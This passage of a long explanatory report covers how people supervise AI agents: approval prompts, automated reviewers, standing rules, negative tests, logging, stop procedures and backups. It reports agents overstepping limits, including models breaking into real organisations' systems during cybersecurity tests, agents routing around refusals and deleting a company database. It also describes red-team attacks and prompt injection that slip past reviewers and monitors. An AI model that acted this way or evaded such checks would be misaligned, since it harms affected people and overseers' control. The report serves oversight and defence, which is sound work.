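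The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only 6 of the commands that the testers stopped.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

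If either a refusal or a block had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught only about 5% of what the reviewer missed, so they were little use as a backup. Careful experts might do much better, but the experiment didn't include a group of them.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, although testers who click through quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some probably couldn't tell what the command would do, and others may not have cared what happened to a test machine.

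The experiment's main weakness is that the testers had nothing to lose, and people presumably take more care with their own files. Anthropic also designed and paid for the study, and it sells the product that did well. The study doesn't report how often people or the reviewer blocked harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. In an earlier Anthropic test, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, which partly addresses this concern. The true gap between people and the reviewer is probably smaller than the experiment suggests, but it would have to be far smaller for prompts to be the better choice in long coding sessions.

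*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 48% said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they have become less careful over time. Most (77%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is sensible when the prompt shows the risk, but many prompts don't show it.

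### The user sets standing rules

A standing rule lets the user decide what to approve before the agent starts, when they are calmer and less tired. Yan tested whether standing rules help people without a software background. The study had no funding from an employer or institution and paid each participant $10.

The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over one day. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and flagged the other ten as doubtful for the participant to decide. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information,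 deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Model review, with doubtful actions passed to the person | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Participants then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

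The other groups approved less when asked about the same actions, 40% in the group that reviewed every action and 46% in the group with model review. Part of this difference comes from who saw the prompts, because participants who had chosen "never" for deletion weren't asked about deleting. That can't explain the overall result, since the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't confirm this.

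Choosing "ask" is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what the agent will try to do. For private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones in that category, but they couldn't have known that beforehand. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions in total.

The middle group's result reflects the participants' judgment more than the model's. The model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved nearly half. If it had blocked every action it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the eleven necessary actions, including the airport ride. A designer therefore has to decide what happens when the reviewer is unsure. Kiro's reviewer asks the user, as in Yan's study, while Claude Code's usually blocks the action and lets the agent look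 for another way.

Yan's study was limited to a simulation of a single day, with no real money or data at stake. After the first round of recruitment, Yan added participants to the standing-rules group only, so assignment was not fully random. Results for the first 94 participants were similar, which reduces this concern. The shortfall relative to approval of every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the shortfall relative to model review did not, so the ranking of those two designs remains uncertain.

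Yan also chose the label "overreach", and participants may have welcomed some of the actions it covered. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. But not every approval reflected a settled preference. In 56 cases, participants with an "ask" rule faced an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

Yan's 59.6% and Anthropic's 13.6% come from tests too different to show that ordinary people supervise agents better than professional testers do. Anthropic's testers saw technical commands while they were busy with a coding task, and only one prompt in the session was dangerous. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages", had no other task, and should have refused seven of 18 actions. The two studies also counted different things, since Yan's included overreach that was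 hardly dangerous, such as a $12 insurance policy that nobody asked for. Plain wording may well have helped Yan's participants, but neither study tested its effect separately.

Standing rules are still useful when they settle whether an action is allowed. A "never" rule isn't weakened by fatigue, and a narrow "allow" rule, such as one for messages to a single colleague, removes prompts while permitting little else. Developers often make the opposite mistake to Yan's participants and write rules so broad that they allow almost any command.

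Plain-language rules also have to be matched to the agent's tools. Yan built a program in which a model reads each tool's description and decides whether the tool can delete, spend, send and so on. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and stopped 4% that they shouldn't have. A rule such as "never delete" is therefore a weaker safeguard than a login without permission to delete.

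Software could also learn a user's rules from past choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an assistant could share, and trained a model that predicted their answers with 85% accuracy. Even one to four earlier answers from a user improved its predictions considerably. Such a model could spare users many approval prompts, but it will also learn their bad choices, and Wu and colleagues found that people often grant too much or too little access. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only have been tired.

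### How an automated reviewer works

Claude Code's automated reviewer runs in what Anthropic calls auto mode. Suppose the translator's coding agent wants to run a command that publishes her invoicing website. Documentation from Anthropic describes what happens:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules first. A "deny" rule blocks the command and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt. A narrow "allow" rule lets the command run.
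2. If no rule applies, Claude Code checks whether the action only reads something or edits a file in the project folder. Most such actions run without review.
3. Other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the reviewer. It receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's file of standing instructions.
4. The reviewer decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In the version that Anthropic described in March, a quick check with a bias towards blocking cleared most actions, and the model reasoned at length only about those the quick check had flagged.
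5. An approved action runs. If the reviewer blocks it, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer way.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves the action in question, auto mode resumes.

The last step needs a user present. When a script runs the agent and nobody is there to answer, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

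The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain planted text. But this also means that if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular one, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

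OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, and can look up missing facts. This gives the reviewer more evidence but also exposes it to planted text. When Anthropic added this material to its own reviewer, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach. This was one company's test on its own model, so it doesn't settle which design is better.

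Codex's reviewer also covers less, because it considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits. It doesn't review actions the sandbox permits, such as deleting the project. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Only three of the seven denials led the agent to stop and ask a person, whereas manual approval would have meant 720 prompts.

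### What the reviewer refuses

Claude Code's reviewer has two kinds of block. The stricter kind, which Anthropic calls a hard denial, applies even when the user wants the action to go ahead. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations and individuals can add their own hard denials.

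The user can lift the other blocks by asking for the action specifically. They cover, among other things:

- changes to a live website or service
- mass deletion in cloud storage
- permanent destruction of files that existed before the session
- grants of new access rights
- downloading code and running it straight away.

A general request such as "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but an explicit instruction to overwrite the history of a named branch does. In the translator's case, the reviewer would probably block the upload unless she had asked the agent to publish the site.

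The user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the reviewer will enforce it even if its own rules would permit the action. But the reviewer finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove it. This probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

### Tests of automated reviewers

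Most of the evidence on these reviewers comes from the companies that make them. In March, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases of overreach from its employees' sessions, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The reviewer also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

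In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Yan cites an outside stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated reviewers also missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

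Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer more deliberately in a two-week pilot, described in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). Apollo's researchers inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. They gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the reviewer again with attacks Anthropic had not seen.

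Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. Apollo carried out the attacks, but it worked with Anthropic, and neither company says in its account who paid. The 7% applies only to these attacks, which were more malicious than what an agent would normally do unprompted. Johann Rehberger's later attack on the reviewer showed that 7% isn't an upper limit.

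Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

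These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose 6 out of 10,000 sessions in each mode cause serious harm, and the safety system flags all 6. If it flags 100 manual sessions in total but 250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also look alarming, the shares will be 6% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. Users also chose their own mode at that time, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it adds little evidence beyond the experiment with the testers.

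Together, the tests suggest that an automated reviewer misses perhaps 5% to 20% of dangerous commands. That is clearly better than no checks and very probably better than a person approving commands in a hurry. But Anthropic conceded in March that switching to an automated reviewer was "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every command.

### The reviewer becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended running it in isolated environments. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise, and later versions extended this to every plan. In late October, Anthropic began to make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who never open the settings, including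 many who don't write software, may therefore have an automated reviewer without having chosen one.

This is probably an improvement for most of them, because the realistic alternative to a reviewer is often no check at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting with permission prompts switched off, and Giri and Raina report that 13.4% of Kiro's command-line sessions began with every tool trusted. But the new default doesn't automatically reach the people who need it most, because anyone who has set Claude Code to skip prompts keeps that setting. On most plans, the program offers once to change it.

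The evidence for the change comes mostly from coding. When an agent answers email or buys things, its reviewer has to judge more often what the user wants and less often what a command does. The reviewer makes most of its mistakes when judging consent, and Anthropic has published much less about how well its reviewer handles this kind of work.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on) themselves, even though it found that people approve 86% of dangerous commands. But checking one important change is different from answering the sixtieth prompt in a test session, so the advice makes sense if such reviews stay rare and go to someone who understands the change.

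An "ask" rule can enforce such a review in auto mode, but Anthropic says Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the reviewer. As documented, the person's answer to the prompt is then final, so the person replaces the reviewer for that command instead of adding a second check. An operator who adds "ask" rules for dozens of commands out of caution could easily end up with less protection.

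### Decisions that deserve a person's attention

Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The higher rate shows that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they are good at spotting harmful ones, because most of the rejections are probably about how to do the work rather than about danger. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, and the user usually has an opinion about it. The agent may not keep to an approved plan, so something else still has to check the commands that follow.

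A person's approval is most useful when the decision depends on what that person wants. The translator can't judge whether a shell command is safe, but she knows better than any model whether she meant to cancel a subscription or accept a client's terms. The agent should get her approval before it communicates in her name or does anything that costs money, affects other people or can't be undone. It doesn't need her approval to change files in a folder with a good backup.

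If the person approving an agent's actions would always refuse something, she should forbid it in advance instead of relying on herself to refuse each time. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it administrator rights. Both are good candidates for "never" rules, but it is better still not to give the agent that access at all.

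The content of the approval prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless on their own. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the full rows.

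They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, in one of four displays.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
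| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The prompt in the last display quoted the user's instruction and showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps that proved it, but didn't label the request as a violation. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Whether arranging the facts better helped further is uncertain, since the 95% interval ran from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The unpaid volunteers were probably more suspicious than ordinary users because half the requests they saw were harmful. Even with the best display, they approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

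Approval prompts with enough information to be useful take time to read. At 33 seconds each, five a day take less than three minutes, but 300 would take almost three hours. Such prompts are practical only if the sandbox, the rules and the reviewer have already handled nearly everything else.

The facts in an approval prompt should come from the harness's record of what happened, because an agent that has made a mistake or followed planted text may describe its own action wrongly. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps such a record and traces the source of each file's contents. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89% of 120 harmful requests. A summary based on it would not warn the user about the other 11%, and a user who trusted the summary might be less likely to look for them.

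Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts make clear whether an action is reversible. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, so that an agent doesn't respond to one refusal by trying the same thing with a different command. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, instead of a prompt that delays the work.

The translator can do much of this with her drafts folder, without any new software. The agent saves its replies there through a login that can't send, and she reviews them together once a day, when she isn't in the middle of something else. She checks the recipient and text of each reply, opens any attachment instead of relying on the agent's description, and then sends the reply herself.

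## Testing the limits, watching the agent and undoing its work

The drafts folder protects the translator only if the agent's login cannot send mail. She may have ticked the wrong permission when she created the login, or the agent may still have an older one that can send. Her sandbox may also have failed to start without her noticing. The settings show only what she chose, so she has to test what the agent can actually do.

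### Negative tests

A negative test is a deliberate attempt to do something that should be impossible. IMDA recommends these tests because a policy such as network isolation can fail when an underlying system setting interferes with it. IMDA suggests giving the agent realistic tasks that involve applications or files it should not be able to use, and deciding beforehand what counts as a pass.

The operator has to confirm the test result independently of the agent, because an agent's own account of what it did is unreliable. If the agent says it can't open a file, the operating system may have blocked it, or the model may have declined to try. Only a block counts as a pass, because a model that declined once may try later. The operator should tell the agent that the test is authorised and look for the operating system's error in the log, or run the same command herself inside the agent's sandbox.

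Each test of a blocked action also needs a matching test of an allowed one. An agent may fail to reach a forbidden site only because the Wi-Fi is down, so the tester should check that it can reach an approved site a moment later. The test should also do no harm if the limit is missing, so it should use a decoy file with a made-up password and copies of old documents.

| Request to the agent | Expected result | Where to confirm it |
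|---|---|---|
| Open a decoy file outside its folder, once with the file tool and once with a shell command | An error both times | The session transcript, which should not contain the made-up password |
| Fetch a page from a site that is not on the allow list | The proxy blocks the request | The proxy's log |
| Send a message to the operator's second address | The mail service refuses | The sent folder and the second inbox |
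| "Clean up the folder" | The agent shows a preview and waits for approval | The folder, which should be unchanged |
| The same request, but the operator refuses approval | Nothing disappears, and the agent doesn't try another way to delete the files | The folder and the list of tool calls |
| The same request late in a long session | The approval prompt still appears | The folder |
| Add a line to its own log or allow list | An error | The file, opened from another account |
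| Work through a long task while the operator uses the stop switch | No new actions | The log, a few minutes later |

The folder example and the advice to test refusals and long sessions both come from IMDA. After a refusal, the agent should stop, or say what it has left undone and ask for new instructions. If it deletes the files with a script instead, the harness applied the refusal to only one command, and the operator should replace the prompt with a login or sandbox that does not allow deletion.

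IMDA also wants tests with planted instructions, especially after the operator installs add-ons. The translator could email herself an invoice containing an instruction to send a test file to her second address. If the file arrives, she has found a gap, but she learns little if it doesn't, because an attacker would write a more persuasive email. Tests of enforced limits are more informative, since a proxy that blocks a site will normally block it whatever prompted the request. She should repeat these tests after each update, new add-on or new login.

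### What the operators misjudged in the 2026 evaluations

Organisations with far more expertise than the translator have been wrong about their own limits. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a mock computer system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

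Anthropic names several checks that could have prevented this or made it less likely, including validating every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs during it. Validating the routes is a negative test, and one attempt to load a public web page from the test machine would probably have revealed the open connection. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

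The first search for past cases also missed a set of transcripts. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that these included a fourth incident, from January. At least one test environment had therefore been online six months before Anthropic discovered the problem. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to operational failure, because the models' written reasoning described the real systems as simulated. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased, given how much evidence suggested the systems were real, and that the models had been reckless. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran parts of that session, the model usually continued. Operators therefore can't rely on a model to notice a missing limit and stop.

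The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a different mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has found no evidence that these actions caused harm, though it admits that in several cases only an alert human prevented harm.

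AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary. A negative test would not have caught the problem, since the connection worked as intended. The remedy is to reconsider the agent's access whenever the operator switches to a more capable model, even if no setting has changed.

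In both sets of tests, the agents' task was to hack something, and they ran without the filters that normally block such work, so an agent that files invoices is very unlikely to behave this way. But the operators made errors that anyone could make, such as misunderstanding a supplier or leaving an old permission in place.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved within the rules, because agents often look for other routes when a task can't be. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), which any operator can do at no cost. An instruction still applies if the agent turns out to have access, whereas a false description may lead the model to misread whatever contradicts it.

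### What to log, and where

Negative tests show only that the limits held when they were tested, so the operator needs logs to find out what happens afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording user prompts, tool calls, uses of memory, decisions, actions and any changes to the agent's privileges. For the translator, a useful log would contain timestamped entries for every request, tool call and its result, block by the sandbox or proxy, and approval.

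The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that operators can compare the agent's reports with system logs. The translator already has some independent records, such as her sent folder, the proxy's log and her card statement. If the agent reports that it filed twelve invoices and the proxy's log shows forty uploads, she should rely on the log.

The harness's transcript, like the other logs, belongs where the agent can't write, such as on another machine. The harness should copy each entry there as it appears, because a nightly copy would give the agent up to a day to change the original before it is copied. The copy needs as much protection as the mailbox.

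Logs soon become too long and repetitive to read in full. The agencies suggest starting with the cases where a guardrail intervened or a person refused an action. For a personal agent, these may be only a few lines a week.

### Signs that should stop the agent

At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on Saturday 25 July, and the organisation's general security monitoring raised an alert about unusual data transfers on the Tuesday morning. The alert came from there because the test itself had no real-time monitoring. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, so nearly all the delay was in detecting the activity. IMDA advises operators not to leave an agent unsupervised for long periods, particularly one that can run commands or use accounts, and suggests setting time limits if they have to.

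The following signs justify stopping an agent and looking into what it has done:

- It tries another route to something that a person or a program has just refused.
- It searches for credentials, asks for wider rights or tries to change its own settings.
- It uses a tool or contacts a site that has nothing to do with the task.
- It sends an unusual amount of data, or sends data when it should be idle.
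- It acts on a chat message that the operator didn't write.
- Its report disagrees with the independent records.

A single blocked request often has an innocent cause, such as an installer contacting a new download site. If the agent were stopped each time, the operator would soon start ignoring the alerts. Clearer signs of trouble should trigger an automatic stop, because nobody can react in time to a deletion that takes nine seconds. Anthropic has built a monitor for its tests that blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape the environment or unexpectedly gets internet access.

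A monitor should judge what the agent does and give little weight to its explanations. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor would have missed the one that worried Anthropic most, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, although catching a known incident is easier than catching a new kind of incident.

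### The stop procedure

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* sets out what to do when an operator suspects that someone has taken over the agent. With IMDA's advice on rebuilding added, it gives an order that suits most agents:

1. **Halt the agent.** End its program on the computer, along with anything it started. Summer Yue told her agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she had "killed all the processes on the host", IBTimes UK reports. OpenClaw then advises closing the Gateway to other computers and disabling risky chats. The operator should also cancel any jobs the agent has scheduled.
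2. **Revoke its credentials.** This covers every credential the agent could have read, including those it never seems to have used. For OpenClaw, that means the Gateway's own password or token and the keys for chat services and models. It is safer to do this from another device, in case malware on the first one records the new passwords.
3. **Preserve the logs.** An operator who restarts the computer in a panic may destroy OpenClaw's log, which is in a temporary folder by default. She should copy the log, the transcripts and the settings first, then look for what the agent did and for any change that widened its access.
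4. **Restore from a clean copy.** IMDA recommends rebuilding the agent's environment from a clean image, because a restart can leave an attacker's changes in place. The agent's memory, cloud storage and connected services may need the same treatment. Otherwise a planted instruction could return with the old memory.

The operator halts the agent first because it can do more damage while they look for the right settings page. They then revoke its keys before investigating, because a thief can use a copied key after the agent has stopped.

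The agencies want organisations to rehearse their response. An individual can do so in a few minutes by stopping the agent from her phone and finding the page on each service where she can revoke its access. If she lists those pages on paper, she can still use the list if she has to shut down the laptop.

### Backups and version control

Some of the losses in Zhong and colleagues' study were permanent because nobody had a backup. PocketOS had backups, but its cloud provider, Railway, deleted them along with the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that Railway later recovered all the data, but PocketOS could not have counted on the recovery.

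Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but deletions requested by a program, which is how PocketOS's agent made its request, took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the 48-hour delay for both kinds of deletion. In its forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway adds that it is separating backups from the disks they copy. A user there points out that backups stored inside a project still disappear if someone deletes the project, although Railway allows 48 hours to recover it.

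At least one backup should therefore be stored somewhere the agent can't access with any of its credentials. For the translator, an external drive that she unplugs after each backup is enough. A synchronised cloud folder is a poor substitute because it copies a deletion to every device, though many services keep deleted files for a while. She should also restore a file now and then to check that the backup works.

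Version control makes it easy to undo changes to code or text, but Zhong and colleagues describe its limits. Git protects only the files the user has chosen to track, which often leaves out secrets and large files. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete unless the harness or sandbox protects it. A user can reduce both risks by committing all work before each task and copying the history to a server where the agent cannot overwrite it.

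### Changes that wait for review

With a backup, the operator repairs damage after it happens. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, keeps the agent's changes away from the real files until the user accepts them. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command. The command finds the usual files and folders, but YoloFS writes every change to a separate store and leaves the originals untouched.
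2. If the command tries to open a file that needs permission, such as a login key in the home folder, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user about that file. The user can allow or deny this one access or turn the answer into a rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.
3. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned attempt so that the user can inspect it.
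4. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit changes, answer permission requests or edit the rules.

The user doesn't have to predict what a task will need, because they can grant access to one file or folder at a time as the agent works. Each permission request concerns a named file, which is easier to judge than a line of shell code.

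In Zhong and colleagues' 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in ten and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any. In one of these, a code formatter deleted two documentation files. The agent went back to the earlier snapshot, read the formatter's script and identified it as destructive. In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as part of the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original.

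On the 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation, YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task without lowering its success rate. Codex, with its own sandbox, also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS reduces interruptions compared with some agents but not all.

These results are promising, but the designers tested their own system, and only on projects of 10 to 41 lines of code, where a missing file is easy to spot. An agent may well overlook the same damage among a thousand changed files. A program answered the prompts instead of people, so the experiment doesn't show that users would reject the three harmful changes the agent accepted. Some users probably wouldn't, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved harmful requests even with the best display.

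YoloFS is free and open source, but it runs only on Linux and works from the command line. The translator can get part of the benefit by giving the agent a copy of a folder, comparing the copy with the original afterwards and copying back the changes she wants to keep. This protects the original only if the agent can't access it.

### What nobody can undo

YoloFS can hold back changes to files, but not emails or bank transfers. It also can't undo the leak of a secret, so it prompts for permission before a program reads a sensitive file.

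Some repair is possible in each case. Revoking a leaked password makes it useless, but there is no way to revoke a leaked customer list. The translator can send a correction after a mistaken email, though the client will already have read the first one. A bank can sometimes recover a payment if the customer reports it quickly, but a criminal will try to move the money before then.

These actions have to be limited or approved beforehand. Where that is impractical, a delay can make an action reversible for a while, as Railway's 48-hour delay does for deletions. The translator could set her mail program to hold outgoing messages for an hour, or have payments leave her account the next morning. A delay works only if she checks the pending actions before it ends and the agent can't shorten it.

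## Skills a person needs to run an agent safely

Delaying a payment protects the translator only if she reviews it before the money leaves her account, and most other controls also depend on her. For example, she has to know which folders to leave out of a sandbox and be able to find the stop switch quickly. Seven skills cover most of what an operator has to do, and she can check whether she has each one in a few minutes.

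### Seven abilities and a test for each

| Ability | Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the agent can reach | Write down from memory every folder, account and key it can use, then compare the list with its settings and with each service's page of connected apps | Nothing important is missing |
| Set a boundary and test it | Predict what will happen when the agent uses a shell command to open a decoy file outside its folder, then try it | The prediction is right, and the person can find the error in the log |
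| Recognise a permission that amounts to full control | Sort four permissions into narrow and nearly unlimited: add files to one folder, run any Python command, read the main mailbox, control Docker | Only the first is narrow |
| Tell trusted from untrusted content | For one task, name everyone who could have written each thing the agent reads | Attachments, calendar invitations and the agent's own memory all count as untrusted |
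| Judge whether an action can be undone | For a deleted file, a sent email, a cancelled booking and a paid bill, say who could reverse it and until when | Each answer is specific ("the bank, until tomorrow morning") or a plain no |
| Stop the agent and revoke its credentials | Start a long, harmless task, stop it from another device, then open the page that revokes each login | It takes under five minutes, and the agent does nothing more |
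| Restore lost data | Pick a file at random and restore last week's version to a new folder | The file opens, and the agent has no access to the backup |

Some harnesses help with the first two tests. OpenClaw documents two commands for this: `openclaw sandbox explain` prints the limits that will actually apply to the agent's commands, and `openclaw security audit` flags settings that have drifted. Neither is likely to list an old password in a text file, so the translator still has to go through her folders and accounts herself.

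Two answers in the third test are easy to get wrong. An agent that can read a mailbox can use password-reset emails to take over many of the accounts registered to that address. An agent that controls Docker can usually start a container with the host's whole disk mounted inside it. In the fourth test, people may forget that an email from a known client also counts as untrusted.

The sixth test needs to be checked again half an hour later. By default, OpenClaw wakes its agent every 30 minutes even if nobody has messaged it, according to Chua's *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a software engineer's blog post, so the agent may seem to have stopped when the program has actually restarted itself in the background.

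None of these tests requires programming, though the second and sixth are easier for someone who can use a command line. They are also a poor measure of how a person behaves under pressure. Someone who knows that a sent email can't be recalled may still approve one carelessly at the end of a long day.

### Rules that allow almost anything

Of the seven abilities, Anthropic's usage data bears most directly on recognising full control. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts with the name of an interpreter (a program, such as `python` or `node`, that runs whatever code it receives).

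A user who writes the Python rule probably wants the agent to run only the project's own scripts. But the rule also lets the agent write new code in the command itself, including code that deletes a folder or uploads a key, and run it without a prompt.

Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. The first reading is more natural, and it means that about 97% of the people who wrote a rule had written one that allowed nearly anything. On the second reading, about a quarter of all users had written such a rule. Broad rules are common either way, and Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

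It is harder to say whether this shows ignorance or a knowing choice. The quarter of sessions that started with permission checks off look mostly like choices, because users have to select a mode named for bypassing permissions. That can be a sensible choice inside a container that holds nothing valuable, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of these sessions ran in one. Anthropic writes that fatigue with permission prompts was pushing engineers at the company Gusto towards bypassing the checks. Those engineers presumably knew what they were switching off, though they may not always have known what could happen as a result.

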